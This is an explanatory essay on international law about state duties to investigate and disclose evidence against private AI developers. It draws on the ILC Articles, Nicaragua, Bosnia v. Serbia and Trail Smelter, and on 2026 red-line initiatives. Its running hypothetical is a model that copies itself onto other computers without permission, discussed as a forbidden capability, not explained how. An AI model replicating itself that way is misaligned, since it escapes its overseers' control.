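# State duties to investigate and disclose evidence about private AI developers

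## Why a state is asked to answer for a private AI developer

International law sets out what a government owes other countries when a private business under its authority harms them. Courts and arbitrators developed these rules for smelters, paper mills and similar plants, and it is not yet settled how they apply to companies that build artificial intelligence. The rules are especially hard to apply when a government accuses an AI company in another country of crossing a limit that states have agreed on, and nearly all the evidence needed to decide the matter is in the company's own files. The legal question is then whether the government with power over the company must investigate the charge, obtain the evidence and hand it over.

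Companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day. By 2022, they accounted for all but three of the dozens of significant models on Stanford University's AI Index. An aggrieved government cannot take a company to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, because Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties. It could sue in the company's national courts, but those courts apply national law, and a limit agreed between governments often does not bind a company until a legislature enacts it.

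An accuser writes to the foreign ministry of the country where the company has its headquarters, and asks what that government knows about the accusation and what it has done in response. Besides the procedural reason for this, there is a practical one: that government can usually order the company to produce documents, and the accuser cannot. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For now, other governments have to pursue that accountability largely through the companies' own governments.

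### The terms

In an invented case, a company with its legal seat and management in Japan rents a data centre in Iceland and trains a model there. The government of Brazil comes to believe, perhaps from an employee's leak, that the model can copy itself onto other computers without permission, and that a treaty forbids building such a model. Japan is the home state, the state where the developer is incorporated and managed and which has legal power over it. Iceland is the host state, where the model is trained or run. Brazil is the accusing state.

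The limit Brazil invokes is an AI red line, an internationally agreed prohibition on a specified AI behaviour, capability or use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal managed by two non-profit organisations, defines the term similarly. Its organisers give examples that restrict uses, such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and examples that restrict behaviours, such as a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation.

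Misuse tends to leave evidence that outsiders can find, such as a weapon on a battlefield or a flood of fake accounts, but a model that can copy itself may never leave the developer's building. The organisers' example of a red line covers development as well as deployment, so a breach could be complete before anyone outside the company has seen anything, and the proof would consist of test results, training records and staff messages. The example also covers systems capable of "significantly improving themselves", and somebody would have to decide what counts as significant before a government could prove or rebut a charge. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave exact definitions to scientists and diplomats.

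In such a case, Japan owes Brazil due diligence. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control, including private ones. Lawyers often trace this idea to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which concerned fumes from a private Canadian smelter. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so the state must make the required effort but does not guarantee the result. If Japan had licensed the developer, inspected it and acted on warnings, and the model had escaped anyway, it might well have met its duty. It could be in breach if it had never checked on the developer, even if no harm followed.

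According to a Columbia Law School blog post, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the International Court of Justice both treated due diligence as an objective standard, not one left largely to the state's discretion. Both were dealing with environmental harm, so applying the point to AI requires further argument.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if neither proves a fact. Normally the party that asserts a fact has to prove it, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute over a mill on a border river. If Brazil brought a claim against Japan over a Japanese AI developer, Brazil would therefore have to prove what happened inside the company.

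In the 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), some AI scientists say developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross red lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. This proposal is about how companies should justify themselves, and it does not change who has to prove what when one state sues another.

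### Three questions in one accusation

Brazil's complaint raises three separate legal questions: whether the other state must investigate, whether it must disclose what it finds, and whether Brazil may presume it guilty if it fails to do so. An answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether Japan must investigate depends on what due diligence requires and how strong Brazil's grounds for the accusation are. If the duty exists, Japan could breach it by ignoring a serious and well-supported accusation, even if the accusation later turned out to be wrong. The company's innocence would presumably reduce whatever Japan owed Brazil, but it would not show that Japan had exercised due diligence.

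Disclosure needs its own legal basis. Suppose a Japanese regulator reads a company's training records, finds the fault and orders the company to delete the model. Japan has then investigated, and has arguably done what prevention requires, without telling Brazil anything. It may have good reasons not to share its findings, since the file will contain trade secrets, possibly intelligence material, and conceivably instructions for building what the red line forbids. A government that would refuse to send such a file to a rival might still show it to an international body under a confidentiality rule, or to a court in closed session.

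If Japan neither investigates nor discloses, whether it loses the case depends on proof, and that question arises only if a court has jurisdiction. Brazil still carries the burden of proof when Japan stays silent, so Japan could refuse every request and win because Brazil had only one leaked document. Japan could also investigate, disclose everything and lose on the evidence it supplied. A home state that expects disclosure to hurt its case more than silence would has a strong reason to stay silent, so the practical value of the duties to investigate and disclose depends heavily on what judges may infer from a refusal.

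### What states had agreed by late 2026

All of this presupposes a red line that states have accepted, and by late 2026 they had accepted very little that binds them.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines opened on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with over 200 prominent signatories and more than 50 organisations, according to an account on the OECD's AI policy site. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and a co-founder of OpenAI. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

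The timetable in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more modest than its headline. By the end of 2026, the organisers envisaged either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them, so even full success would have left a binding treaty some way off. So far the campaign has only laid groundwork, through six workshops and contact with diplomats from over twenty countries. Workshop participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, offensive hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction.

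In September 2026, international red lines on AI were still only a proposal. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked for them in a speech to the Human Rights Council. Two weeks later, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories called for mandatory testing before release, by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. The countries represented included Germany, Canada, Singapore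 and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The signatories did not prohibit anything or open treaty talks.

Both states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as the first signatories. The call stayed open for others to join, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury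 Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

The Paris signatories jointly committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to independent third-party evaluation. The developers' own commitment on outside testing is weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". With these qualifications, a company could probably keep the promise without changing its practices.

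The language on incident alerts is even softer. Under a general commitment to information sharing and early warning, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between governments, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The signatories do not commit to answering a foreign government's questions or to opening an inquiry when one complains. The governments did acknowledge that legal frameworks need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including where harm crosses borders, which is close to admitting that the present frameworks leave it unclear. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it from that passage.

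Stanciuc reported that the French Center for AI Safety complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The centre is one of the two organisations behind the Global Call, so it is hardly neutral, but the text supports the complaint. The signatories set no shared risk limits and created no procedure for a state that thinks another signatory has broken its commitments.

The United States matters most here because it is the home state of many leading developers, and its government has favoured lighter regulation. In September 2026, President Donald Trump hosted a group of leading executives, and the agreement they signed relies mostly on companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

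At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

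Talks on autonomous weapons, a much older subject of diplomacy, were apparently no further along. In September, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum called for treaty negotiations to begin at a review conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 24 November, Guterres was still asking states to start the negotiations.

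There appears to be no binding global red line on AI with a procedure for settling disputes between states. The evidence is indirect but consistent, and consists mainly of senior officials asking for the first steps towards one. Existing commitments fall short in different ways. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which is not binding. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but that was a political understanding.

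The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the first treaty on AI. Its rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law are fairly general, and each party assesses for itself whether a particular use of AI calls for a ban. Parties in a dispute are to settle it through negotiation or another peaceful means they both accept.

The European Union comes closest to giving states a legal way to hold each other to account over AI. The EU AI Act bans certain applications, and under the EU treaties one member state can take another before the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law. That might help France in a dispute with Germany, but the procedure is only for member states, so Brazil could not use it against Japan.

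The lack of a global dispute procedure matters in practice because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. A government with a complaint about an American or Chinese developer would need the home state's consent to sue that state there, unless a treaty both states have joined sends the dispute to the Court.

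## Two legal routes from a company's conduct to a state's responsibility

Even in a court with jurisdiction, Brazil would have to show that Japan itself broke international law, not just that a Japanese company did something forbidden. Brazil could argue that the company's act legally counts as Japan's own, which lawyers call attribution. Or it could accept that the act was private and argue that Japan failed in its own duty to prevent the act, supervise the company or investigate afterwards. Brazil could make both arguments in one case, but they need different evidence, and against most AI developers only the argument from Japan's own failure has much chance of success.

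### When a company's act counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility on 3 August 2001. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) provides an unofficial text. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats their main rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

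The Commission rejected the idea that a state is responsible for everything its citizens and companies do, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. A company's conduct is therefore not attributed to Japan just because the company is registered there. There must be a closer link between the state and the conduct, and Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 set out the most relevant links.

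Article 4 covers state organs, including ministries, regulators, courts, intelligence agencies and regional governments. A decision by a California regulator is therefore an act of the United States, even if the federal government has no power to overrule it.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. One of the Commission's examples is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for its ticket sales. The Commission calls this a narrow category, and a company does not fall within it merely because a law permits its activity as part of ordinary regulation.

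Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Kubo Mačák, writing about cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests. The Commission's commentary supports him at least on the point that proof of any one is enough. An accuser who cannot prove day-to-day control might therefore succeed by proving a single written order.

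Control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for their abuses. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations during which the abuses were committed. Even general control over a force that depended heavily on American help was not enough.

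The Court kept to this test in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the genocide of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and other support, and had paid some of its officers. The Court still declined to attribute the killings to Serbia, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed or effectively controlled that particular operation. It also rejected, as a general rule of state responsibility, the looser "overall control" test that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in *Tadić*. Under a separate test, a state is responsible for a group so completely dependent on it that the group is in effect its organ, but the Bosnian Serb forces did not meet that standard either.

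No court has applied these tests to training an AI model. The closest equivalent to a military operation is probably the individual training run, or the decision to release a particular model. If so, Brazil would have to connect a Japanese official to that run or release. Evidence that the government had promoted the company in general would not be enough.

Article 11 attributes private conduct to a state that later clearly and unequivocally acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Approval alone is generally not enough, so Japan would not adopt a developer's conduct if a minister called the company a national champion and dismissed the accusation. A government that learned of a self-copying model and ordered the company to keep it running for an intelligence service would be much more likely to be held responsible.

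### When the state answers for its own failure

Both kinds of responsibility arose in the *Tehran Hostages* case. On 4 November 1979, militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In 1980, the International Court of Justice found that the evidence did not show the militants were acting for Iran when they attacked. But it held Iran responsible from the start for its own failure to protect the embassy. Iran's authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that action was urgent, had the means to act and did nothing effective.

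About two weeks later, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the militants would keep holding the embassy and its staff to put pressure on the United States. Other Iranian authorities repeatedly endorsed the policy and carried it out. The Court held that this approval, and the decision to continue the occupation and detention, turned them "into acts of that State". From then on, Iran was responsible for the militants' actions as well as for its own failure to stop them.

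The principle that a state is responsible for its own neglect predates the modern courts. In 1923, unknown attackers on Greek soil killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general, and several others on an international commission marking Greece's border with Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state in Greece's position was responsible only if it had neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The duty to pursue, arrest and try is useful to an accuser in an AI dispute because it covers what a government does after the event. The panel was considering political murder, though, so applying its reasoning to a company's training records requires further argument.

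In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it still held that Serbia had breached its own duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and knew, or should have known, that there was a serious risk of genocide, but it did not show that it had done anything to stop them.

The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The same condition could apply to an AI red line, depending on its wording. If a treaty obliged Japan only to prevent companies from building self-copying models, Brazil might have to prove that a company had built one. Japan could breach a separate duty to license developers, inspect them or answer complaints even if no company had built such a model.

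Attribution is harder to prove than a failure to prevent harm, but it brings a larger remedy. If the company's act is attributed to Japan, Japan has itself crossed the red line and owes full reparation for the resulting injury. A state that merely failed to prevent harm may owe much less. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide because the Court could not conclude that Serbia would have averted the killings by doing what the law required. The Court treated its declaration that Serbia had breached the Convention as sufficient redress. An accuser in an AI case could face the same difficulty if nobody can tell whether an earlier inspection would have stopped the training run.

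### Evidence about the company and evidence about the state

The Commission left questions of evidence and proof out of its Articles altogether. They determine what Brazil has to establish, but not how.

To attribute the company's conduct to the state, Brazil needs evidence of what the company did and of its link to the state. Evidence of the conduct is mostly in the company's own files, while the link would appear in contracts, written orders, meeting minutes or an official's testimony. Some of this material would be in the government's files, and governments are reluctant to disclose such documents. Bosnia, for example, could see some Serbian defence council papers only with passages blacked out.

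To show neglect, Brazil needs evidence of what Japan knew, when it knew it, what powers it had and how it used them. This would include inspection reports, licence conditions, internal warnings, the regulator's staffing and any correspondence with the developer. None of it has to describe the model. Even complete and accurate test results could prove that the company crossed the red line without showing whether the government had been careless.

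An outsider can obtain some evidence about a government's vigilance without anyone's help. Brazil can read Japan's statutes to see whether any authority may inspect a developer, and look for published enforcement decisions. It can also create evidence that Japan knew of an allegation by sending a detailed diplomatic note and keeping proof of delivery. The embassy's calls for help provided such evidence of knowledge in Tehran. After receiving the note, Japan could hardly claim not to have heard of the allegation, although it could still dispute whether the note was serious enough to require action.

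This makes the argument from neglect easier to use, but Brazil may still need the company's secret files. If it has to prove that the forbidden event occurred, it needs the company's evidence. Even if it relies on a separate duty to supervise, it might need some of that evidence to show that a competent inspector would have found a problem.

### Four kinds of AI company

Attribution will usually fail for an ordinary private developer. Any decision by the government to grant the company a licence, tax relief or cheap electricity is an act of the state, but the company's later training run is not. An accuser could still challenge the government's own conduct by arguing that it granted the licence carelessly or ignored warnings.

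A defence contract strengthens the link between a company and a state, but attribution depends largely on the contract's terms. Suppose Japan's defence ministry pays a developer for a model that finds flaws in software. Under *Nicaragua*, payment alone would not make the company's conduct attributable to Japan. But if the ministry specified that the model must be able to copy itself onto other machines without permission, the company would be acting on the state's instructions, and attribution would be fairly straightforward.

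The case is difficult if the ministry asked only for the flaw-finding model and the model's ability to copy itself emerged during training. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. For conduct beyond the instructions, the Commission suggests asking whether it was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". A capability that emerges from training the ministry ordered seems closer to incidental, but a court could reasonably disagree. If ministry engineers had effective control of the training run, the state would be responsible for it even if the company had ignored particular instructions. Close supervision may therefore expose a ministry to attribution more than simply buying the finished product would, although it also helps the ministry show vigilance.

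A developer might also exercise public powers. The Commission mentions airlines with delegated powers over immigration control. An AI company that decided visa applications under a similar legal delegation could fall under Article 5 for those decisions, but not for the models it sells to other customers.

The December 2026 reports about cryptography research are a test of a third relationship, in which an agency asks a company to stop. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported these to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. The companies did not announce a pause in research.

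Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and first access to significant findings, but Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request from the administration, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

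If the reports are right, the request itself is an act of the United States, even if it was informal, because the NSA is a state organ. The Commission cites a 1988 trade panel case about the Japanese government's guidance to computer chip exporters as an example of guidance that is clearly attributable to the state even though its recipients are private companies. Whether giving the guidance breaks any rule is a separate question.

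It is less clear whether the request makes the companies' conduct attributable to the state. A company that paused because the NSA told it to was arguably acting on instructions, but pausing research does not cross any proposed red line. For attribution, the instruction has to relate to the conduct the accuser complains about. If a company secretly continued and built something forbidden, it would have defied the government, and the request would hardly support attribution. If the agency had instead told the company to continue in secret, the case for attribution would be strong.

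If an agency ordered a developer to withhold test results from a foreign government, the withholding itself might count as the state's act, and its legality would depend on whether the state had a duty to disclose the results. The joint statement describes only consulting a government about disclosure, which is different from taking orders from it.

The reports would be more useful to an accuser as evidence about vigilance. They suggest that the US government learned of sensitive findings from unreleased models and could halt research at leading companies, apparently without a new statute. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. A government with that much influence would struggle to argue that it could not ask the same companies about a suspected breach of a red line.

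This inference is limited because the companies may have cooperated out of agreement with the government, and cryptography may be unusual. Geo News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. Even if officials can influence code-breaking research, they may not be able to recognise a self-copying model or hear about one in time. If the NSA does get a first look at significant findings, however, the state's own files will contain some of the evidence about the companies' conduct in cryptography.

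State-owned developers are easier to connect to a government, but ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when the state is the only shareholder. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the Iranian revolution, refused to attribute a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

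A state-owned AI laboratory that trained a forbidden model on its own commercial initiative would therefore probably remain legally separate from the government. An accuser would look for a shareholder instruction, a direction to the board or public powers granted by law. A laboratory that is part of a ministry is a simpler case because its conduct falls under Article 4. Ownership also matters to claims of neglect, because a government that appoints the directors and can demand internal reports can more easily find out what the laboratory is doing than an ordinary regulator can.

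### Which state owes the duty

Suppose that the Icelandic data centre in Brazil's complaint belongs to an American cloud provider, and that part of the Japanese company's training team works in Canada. The governments of Iceland, the United States, Japan and Canada can each affect the project, but there appears to be no international judgment on how to divide a duty of vigilance over AI training among them.

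Territory is the best-established basis. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice based a state's liability for acts affecting other states on "physical control of a territory", whether or not the state had lawful title to it. The International Law Commission took a similar view in its separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, giving priority to the state where a hazardous activity takes place when several states have jurisdiction over it. Those articles concern harm with physical consequences, so they would not cover every AI red line.

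On this basis, more than one state could have a duty to act. Iceland seems the most obvious, since it can send inspectors to the building and shut down the machines. But managers in Tokyo may approve the training run, review the test results and decide whether to release the model, and these activities take place on Japanese territory. Canada could have a narrower duty concerning the work its resident engineers do. Iceland, meanwhile, might know little about what runs on the servers. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters, the Court refused to conclude from territorial control alone that a state must have known of an unlawful act in its territory.

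Nationality is a weaker basis for state responsibility when a company acts abroad. International law usually treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, as the Court explained in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). That case was about which state may bring a claim to protect a company, so it does not show that the same state must control everything the company does overseas. The UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights take the position that human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate their companies' activities abroad.

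Japan's link to the developer goes beyond nationality, because the company's headquarters and decision-makers are there too. A country where the company had only a postal address would have a much weaker link, though it could still demand corporate records or threaten to strike the company off its register. Individual engineers' nationality probably adds little to a country's link, but it can complicate access to evidence. According to Geo News, one of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the United States classified it.

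Control could extend responsibility to states with no territorial link. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court assessed a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, based on its distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links to those people. A similar test for AI could make the United States responsible because it can give orders to the cloud provider. However, the Court confined its reasoning to the Genocide Convention, and a provider may know how much computing power a customer uses without knowing what the customer's model can do. A duty on the provider's state would be easier to defend after a specific warning that the provider was helping to run a forbidden model.

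Several states can owe a duty at the same time. Under Article 47, where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but it may not recover more than its total loss. In an AI case, each state would more often be responsible for a separate failure. Iceland would be responsible for ignoring the data centre, and Japan for failing to question the managers.

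Brazil would not necessarily have to sue them all. The International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it must first rule on the responsibility of a state that is not a party to it. But in *Nauru v. Australia* (1992), it allowed a claim over phosphate mining to proceed against Australia alone, although Britain and New Zealand had shared in administering the island. A court could probably judge Iceland's inspections without first deciding whether Japan had been careless too.

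The law of the sea has a clearer rule for companies that mine the deep seabed. A company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, from that state too. Each sponsor then has a duty to ensure that the company complies. AI developers have no equivalent sponsorship system, so Japan and Iceland could each refer Brazil's questions to the other.

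## What Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills decided about private plants and proof

In the two best-known disputes over a private plant near a border, it was clear which government had to answer for the plant. The Trail smelter was in Canada and belonged to a Canadian company. The Fray Bentos pulp mill was in Uruguay, and Argentina sued only Uruguay, although a Finnish company had set up the firms that built the mill. Most of the argument was therefore about what each plant had done, how to prove it and what each government should have done. Brazil would face the same questions in a claim over an AI developer, with much less evidence of its own.

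### A complaint about smoke

The Trail smelter processed zinc and lead in a gorge in British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States. Its owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, built two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927, and by 1930 the plant was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. Much of it drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State.

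In 1926, a farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint, and others followed. The company was the first to investigate. It concluded that its fumes were doing damage and paid farmers for about two years to settle their claims. The settlements ended around the time local residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent.

The US government first raised the matter with Canada in June 1927, and the two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission in 1928. The commission, a standing US-Canadian body, could report on the facts but not issue a binding ruling. In 1931, it unanimously put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The governments did not both accept the report, and in 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

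The United States and Canada signed a convention on 15 April 1935. Canada promised to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and did so that November. The convention also created a tribunal of three jurists to decide whether the smelter had caused damage since then, what compensation was due, and how the smelter should operate in future. The tribunal issued decisions in 1938 and 1941, which discuss wind, trees and hay at length. The United Nations later reprinted them in its series of arbitral awards, as UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941).

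### Farms open to inspectors, and recorders on both sides

Article X of the convention let investigators for either government, or for the tribunal, enter "any of the properties upon which damage is claimed to have occurred", which were American farms and forests. This helped Canada test the accusation, but it gave the United States no right to send inspectors into the smelter. If an AI treaty copied this clause, Japanese investigators could examine the Brazilian computers on which Brazil said it had found a copy of the model, but Brazilian investigators would have no right to enter the developer's offices.

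The tribunal's neutral judges inspected the accused company's smelter in July 1937, on the same trip as their tour of the valley. The convention gave the tribunal a general power to make whatever investigations it thought necessary, although the accuser's own experts had no right of entry under Article X.

The most useful evidence came from automatic recorders that measured sulphur dioxide in the air. Both governments had installed them, and Canada ran two on American soil, including one on Stroh's farm. The tribunal called the data "very satisfactory" and used them to correct witnesses for both governments, who believed that surface winds carried the gas down the valley. Recorders many miles apart often picked up the gas at practically the same moment, which surface winds could not explain. The tribunal concluded that the gas travelled in a higher air stream and came down when the morning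 sun warmed the ground and mixed the layers of air.

Expert opinion was less helpful. The experts agreed that the trees were in poor condition, but the Americans mostly blamed sulphur dioxide, while the Canadians mostly blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. The tribunal thought they were all honest but regretted that the two sides' experts had studied the crops separately and at different times, without comparing conclusions as they went.

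The United States had also failed to collect some evidence it could have collected. To value the timber lost after 1 January 1932, the tribunal needed to know how much had been standing on that date. A 1929 report had advised that a forest engineer, preferably an American government one, should check the company's timber survey by the summer of 1930. The United States did not survey the timber that year, and neither government made a survey as of January 1932, so the tribunal had to start from the company's survey of 1927 and 1928 and adjust it for later fires, fumes and growth. A state that expects a dispute over AI could avoid this mistake by recording, before it accuses anyone, how its own systems behaved and what a released model could do.

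### What the United States recovered

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In 1938, the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, less than 4 per cent of the claim. Timber accounted for $16,000 and other land for $62,000. The tribunal rejected the claims for livestock, property in the town of Northport and lost business. It found no evidence on which to base any finding about the allegation that the company's slag had polluted the river.

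Following a US Supreme Court decision, the Trail Smelter tribunal accepted an approximate figure for the loss once an injury was proven, provided the figure was a "just and reasonable inference" from the evidence. It was stricter about whether the smelter had caused the injury, and most of the American claim failed for lack of proof or causation.

The United States also asked for the cost of its investigations, which for January 1932 to June 1936 alone came to $89,655, more than the whole award. The tribunal refused in 1938 and again in 1941, when it also rejected a further claim of $38,657.79 for the years up to 1940. It distinguished between repairing an injury and finding out whether there was one, what caused it and how far it went. It relied partly on the convention, under which each government paid for presenting its own case, and added that the American lawyers could not name any precedent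 for such a payment. An accusing state might therefore be right about an AI system and still not recover the cost of years of technical work on it.

### The tribunal asks for better evidence

In January 1938, both governments told the tribunal that they had nothing more to present, which started a three-month deadline for its final decision. The tribunal warned that a decision by then would rest on "inadequate and unsatisfactory" data, and the governments agreed to extend the deadline to three months after 1 October 1940. In April 1938, the tribunal settled compensation up to the previous October and put the smelter under a temporary regime while it gathered evidence for permanent controls.

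Two scientists, Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, ran the regime as technical consultants. The United States had originally chosen Dean to advise the tribunal, and Canada had chosen Swain. The company had to employ a meteorologist the consultants approved, install the instruments they wanted, report on the plant's operations in the form they requested, and follow their directions. Canada paid for the consultants and their assistants.

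The tribunal also set limits on emissions for the first summer. During the weeks when certain crops and trees were most sensitive, the smelter could release no more than 100 tons of sulphur a day. A recorder stood at Columbia Gardens, roughly halfway between the smelter and the border. If it showed more than one part per million of sulphur dioxide for three consecutive 20-minute periods in humid daytime air, the company had to cut its emissions to five tons an hour. Over the next two and a half years, the consultants' staff used balloons and aircraft to track the gas. The final report was 374 pages long.

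A court that finds the evidence insufficient normally rules against the party with the burden of proof. The Trail Smelter tribunal could order research instead because the two governments had asked it for a permanent solution and had agreed to wait. It also had a plant it could regulate and a government willing to pay. Brazil could not count on any of these conditions unless Japan agreed to them beforehand.

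The new evidence mostly helped Canada. The United States claimed another $34,807 for damage between October 1937 and October 1940. The tribunal reviewed the records of every fumigation the United States complained about and some others, along with the smelter's monthly sulphur balance sheets and the American scientist's field reports. In its 1941 decision, it concluded that the United States had not proved any injury in those three years. The controls may partly explain this, since average emissions fell from 4,850 tons of sulphur a month in 1937 to 3,250 in 1939. Still, the case shows that detailed company records can help the accused when a neutral body examines them.

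The permanent regime of 1941 included duties to keep records. Under the text in UNRIAA, the company had to keep a table of the sulphur dioxide readings on file and preserve the original weather recordings. It also had to send both governments a monthly summary of its operations, with daily sulphur balances. The company could exceed the normal limits in winter if trained observers saw that the smoke was dispersing well, but it then had to record the circumstances and send both governments a copy within a month.

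The United States received regular operating data about a private company in another country without first having to make an accusation. This is the closest either case comes to what an accusing state would want from an AI developer. But the arrangement came from an award that both governments had agreed in advance to carry out, so it works better as a model for a treaty than as proof of an existing duty to disclose.

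The tribunal rejected one American proposal that would have made proof much easier. The United States wanted a fixed sum to be due whenever the recorders showed more than a certain concentration for a certain time, even if no one could show crop damage. The tribunal thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

### The 1941 rule and Canada's consent

The Trail Smelter tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it drew on US Supreme Court cases between American states. It held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

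The Trail Smelter tribunal took the wording of its evidence condition from a US Supreme Court case about sewage in New York Bay. The Court had required stronger proof than in an ordinary private lawsuit because New York was asking it to use an extraordinary power, control over another state's conduct. The tribunal thought its own power over the smelter was just as extraordinary. The same reasoning would apply if Brazil asked a court to make Japan halt a training run. It would be less persuasive if Brazil wanted only a declaration that Japan had failed to investigate, because the court would not be controlling Japan's conduct. Japan could reply that the tribunal made the condition part of the rule itself, so it applies whatever remedy the accuser wants.

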